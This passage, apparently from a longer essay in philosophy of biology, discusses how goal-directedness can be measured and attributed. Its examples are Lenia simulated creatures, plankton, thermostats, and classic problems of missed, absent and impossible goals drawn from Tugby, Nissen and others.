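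That answer requires a scale on which the marble scores low, and the existing measures do not provide one. In a bowl filled with honey, the marble creeps straight down to the bottom. Every move is good and the path is as short as possible, so the marble scores about 1 for both persistence and plasticity. The bacteria in Lee and McShea's channel scored about 0.04 and 0.71. McShea has suggested that a complete measure would also account for how complex the field is and how precisely the system can follow a path. Until someone develops such a measure, the claim that the marble is "only slightly goal-directed" is a judgement rather than a measured result.

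### A simulated creature without energy

*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) bears on Heylighen's energy requirement. It studies moving patterns in Lenia, a computer simulation on a grid whose opposite edges join. Each cell has a value between 0 and 1. At every step, a fixed rule raises or lowers that value based on a weighted average of the cells around it. Some patterns hold together as they travel across the grid, and researchers call them creatures.

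Cool and colleagues perturbed four of these creatures by hiding parts of the grid. A cell near a hidden region averages only over the neighbours it can still detect. For example, if those neighbours carry three quarters of the usual weight and contribute 0.15, the cell uses 0.15/0.75, or 0.2. The missing information can distort or destroy a creature.

They placed each creature at the centre of ten environments with different hidden regions, started it in 360 directions and ran it for 2,000 steps. Three of the four tended to turn away from hidden regions, although nobody had designed them to. O2u, the most successful, usually began to turn before any of its body was hidden, and did best when it approached at an angle. K4s sometimes collapsed into a different shape and re-emerged travelling the opposite way. K6s often slid along the edge. The fourth, S1s, usually died soon after meeting a hidden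 region.

In a second experiment, Cool and colleagues hid a permanent three-by-three patch of cells at each point on a creature's body. They compared the creature's cell values with a typical version based on 5,400 snapshots, and counted it as recovered once the average difference over five consecutive frames was within the creature's natural variation.

A patch on the right generally made the creature turn left, and a patch on the left made it turn right. The sharpest turns came from patches placed next to points where a patch killed the creature or otherwise prevented recovery. The creature made large turns only when it recovered slowly and became badly distorted while recovering. S1s was vulnerable along most of its front, so it had little chance to turn before it died.

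The creatures recovered their shape but not their direction. Cool and colleagues call this partial equifinality and suggest that the goal, if any, is to preserve the shape. This fits their results better than a goal of avoiding hidden regions, because turning away seems to be a by-product of how the shape recovers. They point out that the turns could have led towards the danger instead.

They argue that Heylighen's restriction wrongly excludes these creatures, which meet many of the classic criteria for goal-directedness in a world with no explicit energy. But the experiment did not vary energy, so it could not show that energy makes no difference. Someone who accepts the restriction can say that the creatures have no goals and that regaining a shape is a more elaborate version of a marble rolling back to the bottom of a bowl. The fact that the computer runs on electricity does not answer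 this objection, because a computer simulating a marble would use electricity too.

Cool and colleagues would rather place marbles, Lenia creatures and people on one scale, according to the structure of their attractors and basins. They leave open whether that structure alone could measure goal-directedness in general. Their results show that a system's energy supply and the complexity of its recovery are separate questions, which are easy to confuse in examples such as mammals and marbles.

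### What goals add to biological explanation

Even a definition that excluded the marble might be of little use to biologists. In *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025), DiFrisco and Gawne criticise the view that all organisms are agents whose goal-directed activity neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They recognise two kinds of goal-directedness: adaptation, which natural selection explains, and the pursuit of goals that an animal represents in its mind. In their view, yeast, ferns and mammals therefore have nothing in common that requires a notion of agency. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept, and that extending it to all of biology risks implying that every organism has some hidden self-awareness.

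DiFrisco and Gawne also criticise the persistence and plasticity account, arguing that it gives no way to tell whether death and being near the ground are goals. Animals tend towards death from many starting points, and gravity keeps many living things in contact with the ground.

The fixed-action baseline can rule out passive return to equilibrium. A dead sparrow falls to the ground without doing anything, so a living sparrow's fall is no evidence that it was trying to get there. Death also fails the test, because an animal that stopped eating and escaping from predators would die sooner, so its actions delay death. These examples are a problem only if we look at where organisms end up and ignore what their actions contribute.

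DiFrisco and Gawne have a stronger point about explanation. If an organism's goal is just the outcome it reliably reaches, it is circular to explain that outcome by citing the goal. They think goals must be linked to something besides the actual outcome, and that natural selection is the best candidate. In the marsupial *Antechinus*, males mate so frantically that they fall ill and die shortly after the breeding season, while males kept apart from females live longer. The behaviour might look self-destructive to an observer, and a biologist would have to count offspring to find out whether it is adaptive.

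Even when selection explains why an organism responds as it does, perturbation tests can still show what it responds to. DiFrisco and Gawne also describe insects that lay eggs on car bonnets, apparently mistaking them for water. They explain this as an evolved response to a cue that used to be reliable. To identify the cue, someone would have to offer the insects different surfaces and see where they lay. The results would predict what the insects do on surfaces that did not exist when the response evolved.

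DiFrisco and Gawne could accept all of this and call it the study of feedback mechanisms, in which case the disagreement is partly about words. Persistence and plasticity accounts allow that mechanisms and selection can explain agency. Their defenders can say that goal-directedness is still real, just as freezing is real even though the behaviour of molecules explains it.

The critics have a stronger case against the idea that a slight degree of goal-directedness in simple systems explains the fuller kind in animals. Birds evolved flight gradually, but saying that their wingless ancestors could already fly a little would not explain how. McShea would need to show that the marble and the bacterium share a cause as well as a description.

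Whether talk of goals is useful also depends on the biologist's purpose. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* argues that goal-based explanations can be shorter than step-by-step accounts, take less computation, and suggest how something might work, though they also risk leaving things out. Levin and Resnik add that people who find molecular explanations sufficient rarely want to replace them with fundamental physics, so these people too choose a level of description for its usefulness. Fulda sets a higher standard, requiring agency to be indispensable to an explanation and not merely convenient. To meet it, defenders of goal-based explanations would need an experiment whose result biologists could predict from an organism's goal, but not from what they knew of its mechanisms and evolutionary history.

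## Handling goals that are missed, absent or impossible

Suppose the investigator hangs a strong lamp over a shallow tank. Even at the bottom, the water is brighter than the plankton usually prefer, so they never reach the outcome they seem to seek. An investigator who counted only arrivals would conclude that they had no such goal. If they swam down as far as they could, that conclusion is probably a false negative.

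A system can fail to reach an end state because it is unlucky or too weak, because the thing it is looking for isn't there, or because nothing could reach that state.

### Missed goals

Tugby gives the example of a homing missile that misses because its target releases decoys. Braithwaite's definition can accommodate a single miss, since it depends on whether the missile would succeed in a variety of circumstances. It has more trouble with systems that rarely or never succeed. The philosopher Lowell Nissen called accounts like Braithwaite's "trial and success" theories because they base a system's goal on the successes of that system or others like it.

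The light-seeking machine that overshoots by more each time never succeeds, so Braithwaite's set of favourable circumstances may be empty. Nagel's definition allows for a system on its way back to its goal state, but this machine gets further away. The feedback definition fits this case best, since the machine still steers by its error relative to the light.

A system's weakness is easier to handle if it shows only in some conditions. Suppose a heater can raise a room's temperature at most 30 degrees above the temperature outside, and it is set to 25. When it is −10 degrees outside, the heater runs at full power and the room stays at 20. When it is 0 degrees outside, the room reaches 25 and the heater cuts back. The heater has the same goal on both days, although the colder day is outside the range in which it can reach that goal.

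### Absent goals

Scheffler raised the problem of the missing goal-object in 1959. Lee and McShea report his argument that people can pursue things that do not exist, such as the Holy Grail or the philosopher's stone. This is a problem for the feedback definition, because Rosenblueth and colleagues held that signals from the goal must direct purposeful behaviour at some time, and a nonexistent object cannot send signals. Braithwaite's definition also fails, because no route can end at a nonexistent object.

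A knight looking for the Grail can correct his course by responding to maps, rumours and the cups he finds, and a defender of feedback could count these as signals. But they don't come from the Grail, so the defender has changed the definition to require signals about the goal instead of signals from it. The defender then has to explain what makes a rumour about a non-existent cup a signal about that cup.

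The cat at an empty mousehole is a milder case than the search for the Grail, because mice exist. The investigator can release one and watch what the cat does, a test that is impossible with the Grail.

### Impossible goals

In 1984 Ehring objected to Nagel's definition with the example of Smith, who tries to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light. As Lee and McShea explain, Nagel required a goal-directed system to be able to adjust its variables until some combination achieves the goal. No setting of Smith's engines can do this, so Nagel's definition implies that Smith does not have the goal, although he plainly does.

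Suppose that each burn of the engines adds half the speed of light, as measured from the ship just before the burn. The rule for adding speeds in relativity is

new speed = (v + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5v),

where v is the old speed as a fraction of the speed of light. Starting from rest, the ship reaches 0.5, 0.8, 0.929 and 0.976. Every burn brings Smith closer to the speed of light, but no number of burns gets him there.

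The feedback definition handles Smith's case better than the knight's. Smith can read from his instruments how far his speed falls short, and he can fire the engines again in response. A system can therefore have an error signal for an impossible goal, provided it can measure its distance from that goal.

### Taylor against Rosenblueth and Wiener

Philosophers were already arguing in 1950 about whether an observer can identify purpose from behaviour alone. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Richard Taylor (1950) attacked the 1943 definitions, noting that if behaviour is any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings, a perfectly still object "behaves" whenever other things move around it. This objection does little to weaken the definitions, because a still object is not active and so would not count as purposeful. More seriously, he doubted whether anyone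 could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

Rosenblueth and Wiener complained in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in the earlier paper. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes a passage in which they imagine a car following a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human driver or mechanical sense organs and controls guided it. An observer could identify either car's goal by putting it in different situations. According to Tugby, they seem to have been willing to count even a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as goal-directed.

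They also complained that Taylor had not given his own account of purpose. He admitted this was fair, and in a second paper he explained purpose in terms of belief and desire. Tugby cites that paper as an early statement of the problem of missed and missing goals.

The car example works for Rosenblueth and Wiener because the man is present, so both cars swerve after him if he dodges. If he had left town yesterday and the car were circling his street, its path would no longer depend on where he is. An observer might not be able to tell whether it was looking for him, for someone else or for a parking space. Taylor could say that the driver's beliefs and desires settle the matter.

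But Taylor used "belief" very broadly. He said that if a chair collapses under a man, we may say the man believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. The evidence for that belief is that he sat down. If observers can ascribe beliefs on such evidence, Taylor has not shown that they need anything besides behaviour to identify a purpose. They may, however, need to see much more behaviour than one trip around the block.

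### From arrival to tendency

The simplest repair is to require only a tendency towards the goal, rather than arrival. Lee and McShea's persistence score P already works this way. It counts moves rather than arrivals, so a salmon that never gets over a waterfall could still have a high P.

P does not help identify the goal, though. Scheffler saw that Braithwaite could drop the requirement that the behaviour reach its goal, but that the same behaviour would then fit many possible goals. Tugby describes nights when his baby son cried and his parents slept through it. The baby may have wanted milk, play or a cuddle, and the crying alone does not show which.

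A natural reply is to ask what would have happened in other circumstances. If milk would have stopped the crying and a toy would not, the baby probably wanted milk. In Scheffler's own example, a dog trapped in a cave paws at the door. The door never opens, but if it had, the dog would have left. On this reply, the dog's goal is the end state it would have reached in suitable conditions.

Nissen objected that statements about what would have happened do not always match the goal. In the Tugby example, a dog paws at the door while there is a deep freeze outside the cave. If the door had opened, the dog would have felt the cold on its nose and stayed inside, but it was still trying to get out when it pawed at the door.

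Adding "provided that the dog's goal did not change" would make the definition circular, because it would define a goal in terms of goals. Woodfield considered adding "if there had been no obstacles", but that requires saying what counts as an obstacle. A complete list of obstacles would be endless. If an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the definition means only that the dog would have got out unless something had stopped it, which is true of any dog.

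### When something removes or blocks a disposition

Tugby noticed that philosophers had run into the same difficulties with dispositions, such as being fragile or soluble. On a simple theory, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. Three kinds of counterexample to such theories have parallels in the debate about goals.

A *fink* removes a disposition just when it is about to show itself. C. B. Martin imagined a device that cuts the power to a live wire at the instant a conductor touches it. No current would flow, but the wire was live until then. In Tugby's parallel case, a cat is waiting for a mouse, and its owner would offer it salmon the moment a mouse appeared. The cat would lose interest in the mouse, although it had been waiting for one. Nissen had described similar cases in 1981, including a person who wants to unlock a door but would give up on seeing an intimidating lock.

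An antidote leaves a disposition in place but blocks its effect. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods can prevent this by absorbing radiation without changing the uranium itself. Tugby draws a parallel with goals by adapting Ehring's example of a bird of prey that keeps wounding its prey instead of killing it. If the prey casts strange shadows that disorient the bird, the bird may still have the goal of killing.

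A *mimicker* produces a disposition's usual effect in something that lacks the disposition. David Lewis described a styrofoam dish that is not fragile but makes an irritating noise when struck. Someone nearby hates the noise so much that he would tear the dish apart on hearing it, so the dish would break if struck. In the same way, the bird behaves as if its goal were to wound.

Lewis tried to exclude finks by requiring that the object keep the internal properties that give it the disposition for long enough to respond. For the cat, the question would be what it would do if a mouse appeared and the cat's state of mind stayed the same. This handles the salmon but not the shadows, because the shadows don't change the bird's internal properties.

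Tugby takes the failure of definitions in terms of hypothetical behaviour as a reason to consider reversing the order of explanation, though he does not claim to have proved that such a definition is impossible. On his view, the cat would chase a mouse because it has a certain power, and that power is directed at catching mice whether or not a mouse ever comes. A missed goal is then an ordinary case of a power that never shows its effect.

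This gives the right answer in the failure cases, but Tugby reports that critics of one version of the theory object that a basic "directedness" is no easier to understand than the dispositions it was meant to explain.

An investigator may be able to use a looser test. Tugby mentions a proposal by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman that something has a disposition if it would show the effect in a suitable proportion of cases. Suppose someone opened the cave door on 100 nights, and the dog left on 95 of them but stayed in on the five that were freezing. Those five nights would not count against its having the goal of getting out. If a dog that merely wandered about would have left on 20 of the nights, the difference between 95 and 20 is good evidence that this dog has the goal.

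This fits persistence and plasticity accounts well, because they already allow a system's range to have limits. Someone still has to judge which nights to sample and what proportion is suitable, and Tugby notes that critics have worried about triviality here too. If almost every night were freezing, the dog would hardly ever leave.

### An internal representation of the goal

Another reply puts the goal inside the system. According to Tugby, Frederick Adams holds that a feedback system receives its signals from a representation of the target, not from the target itself. In a thermostat, the position of the dial might represent the target temperature. Okasha's account is similar.

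The heater shows what a representation can add. When it is −10 degrees outside, the heater runs at full power and the room stays at 20, whether the dial is set to 25 or 28. Someone who watched only the heating and the room could not tell the two settings apart, but the dial shows which one was chosen. It would also show a setting of 90 degrees, which the room will never reach.

The usual objection is that simple machines do not represent anything. People can read a temperature off a thermostat's dial, but that does not mean the thermostat represents the temperature for itself. Tugby cites Woodfield for the alternative view that talk of machines representing things is a metaphor or analogy drawn from minds. If so, such talk cannot explain what gives a thermostat its goal. Tugby adds that representing something non-existent seems to require intentionality, the way a thought can be about something.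 Intentionality may itself be a goal-like notion, in which case appealing to representation would not explain goals in terms of anything simpler.

The objection is much weaker for the knight. He can think about the Grail, and his thoughts explain why he rides to one valley and not another. A defender of persistence and plasticity could accept that a representation causes the knight's behaviour without making representation part of the definition for every system. For the heater, an investigator doesn't even need to see the dial and can tell the two settings apart by waiting for milder weather. When it is 0 degrees outside, the room settles at 25 with one setting and 28 with the other.

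### Whether suitable conditions can rescue an impossible goal

No weather, fuel or engine would take Smith's ship past the speed of light, so the claim that he would succeed in suitable conditions must refer to conditions with different laws of physics. It is hard to say what his engines would do under those laws, or whether he would still have the same ship.

Tugby thinks such statements can still make sense. Scientists reason about frictionless planes, although our world may never contain one, and a car may have the power to move in a certain way on such a plane. In the same way, Smith's behaviour might be directed at a speed that nothing can reach. Carrie Jenkins and Daniel Nolan accept many dispositions whose effects are impossible, while Barbara Vetter rejects them because she ties powers closely to what is possible.

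Goals that are impossible as a matter of logic are harder still. Suppose a mathematician tries to prove that every number of the form

2^(2ⁿ) + 1

is prime, starting with n = 0. The first five (3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537) are prime, but the next is 4,294,967,297, which equals 641 × 6,700,417. The claim is false, so there is no proof to find under any laws of physics.

On the standard logic of counterfactuals, any counterfactual that supposes something impossible is true. If a proof is impossible, "if there were a proof, she would find it" is true, but so is "if there were a proof, she would burn it". The counterfactual reply therefore does not identify her goal. Some philosophers reject that logic, but they would still have to say which impossible situations count as suitable.

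Tugby allows that cases like this may involve a separate kind of goal-directedness that depends on a person's intentions, though he regards the resulting theory as somewhat disunified. A behavioural account could instead assign the mathematician an achievable goal, such as an argument in which she can find no mistake. That would predict most of what she does. But if a colleague pointed out a mistake she had missed, she would go back to work, which suggests that she wanted an argument with no mistakes and not merely one that satisfied her. The same difficulty arises with the thermostat's sensor and the room.

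### What to observe when the end state never comes

*The direction of corrections.* The overshooting machine turns right when the light is to its right and left when the light is to its left, so every turn starts in the correct direction. An investigator who counted a turn as good only when it reduced the error would find no good turns. A machine that chose its direction at random would turn the correct way three times in a row only one time in eight. A longer series, with the lamp in different places, would show that the machine responds to the light but corrects too much.

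Corrections can be informative even if the goal does not exist. The knight rides to the next valley if someone tells him the Grail is there, but not if they tell him a chest of gold is there. The investigator cannot measure the knight's distance from the Grail, but can measure how reliably he moves towards the places where he has been led to expect it. The investigator would then apply Lee and McShea's formula to those places, because the Grail has no location.

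A salmon may stop leaping because it has cleared the waterfall or because it is exhausted. Letting it rest below the waterfall distinguishes these explanations, because an exhausted fish that still has the goal should start leaping again. The objects a searcher rejects also help identify the goal. If the knight examines a fine gold cup and rides on, he was not simply looking for gold cups. A convincing forgery might end his search, but if he sets out again after learning that it is fake, the forgery was not what he wanted.

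People may also stop when they learn that a goal is impossible. Smith's burns are consistent with trying to pass the speed of light and with trying to go as fast as he can. If someone persuaded him that passing the speed of light was impossible, he would have a reason to stop if that was his only goal, but not if he wanted to go as fast as he could. Similarly, the mathematician would probably stop looking for her proof when she saw the factors of 4,294,967,297, which would be evidence of what she had been trying to do. This test only works on systems that can understand that a goal is impossible, so it can't be used on a thermostat.

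*Behaviour once the obstacle is gone.* In the shallow tank, plankton would gather at the bottom whether they seek their usual brightness or simply prefer the bottom. To distinguish the two, the investigator can dim the lamp until water of the usual brightness lies halfway up the tank. Plankton that seek that brightness should rise to it, while those that prefer the bottom should stay there. The investigator can test the dog in the cave the same way by opening the door, but should do so more than once and not only in freezing weather.

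Removing an obstacle is most informative when it leaves the system itself unchanged. If an engineer rebuilt the overshooting machine to turn by half its error, it would settle on the light. This would show that its turns had been too large. But an engineer could also rebuild it to settle on something else, so its behaviour before the repair is better evidence that it was steering by the light.

### A reliable outcome that is not the goal

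The opposite error is to mistake a constant outcome for the goal when it results from a fault. Suppose an archer's sight is out of line, so that her arrows land five centimetres to the left of the bullseye. If someone moves the target, the arrows still land five centimetres to the left of the bullseye. Her shooting is plastic and persistent with respect to a spot she is not trying to hit.

Straightening the archer's sight can show whether her goal is the spot or the bullseye. If her arrows then hit the bullseye and she keeps shooting the same way, the spot was never her goal. If she starts aiming further left to hit the spot again, it was. Showing her where her arrows land would also help, provided she can adjust her aim. Moving the target would not help, because the spot and the bullseye move together.

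If shadows cause Ehring's bird to miss its prey, the investigator could run a similar test by lighting the prey evenly and seeing whether the bird kills it. If a defect in the bird's eyes causes the misses, curing the defect changes the bird. Tugby argues that the bird can still have the power to kill despite the defect, as long as it has, say, the right anatomy and psychology.

The torpedo with its rudder connected backwards is a harder case, because nothing in its behaviour suggests that it is failing. Barandiaran and Rama require an account to allow for error, but a purely behavioural account can say the torpedo errs only when it fails to get away from ships. An account that says the torpedo ought to hit them has to appeal to something other than behaviour, such as its designer's intentions.
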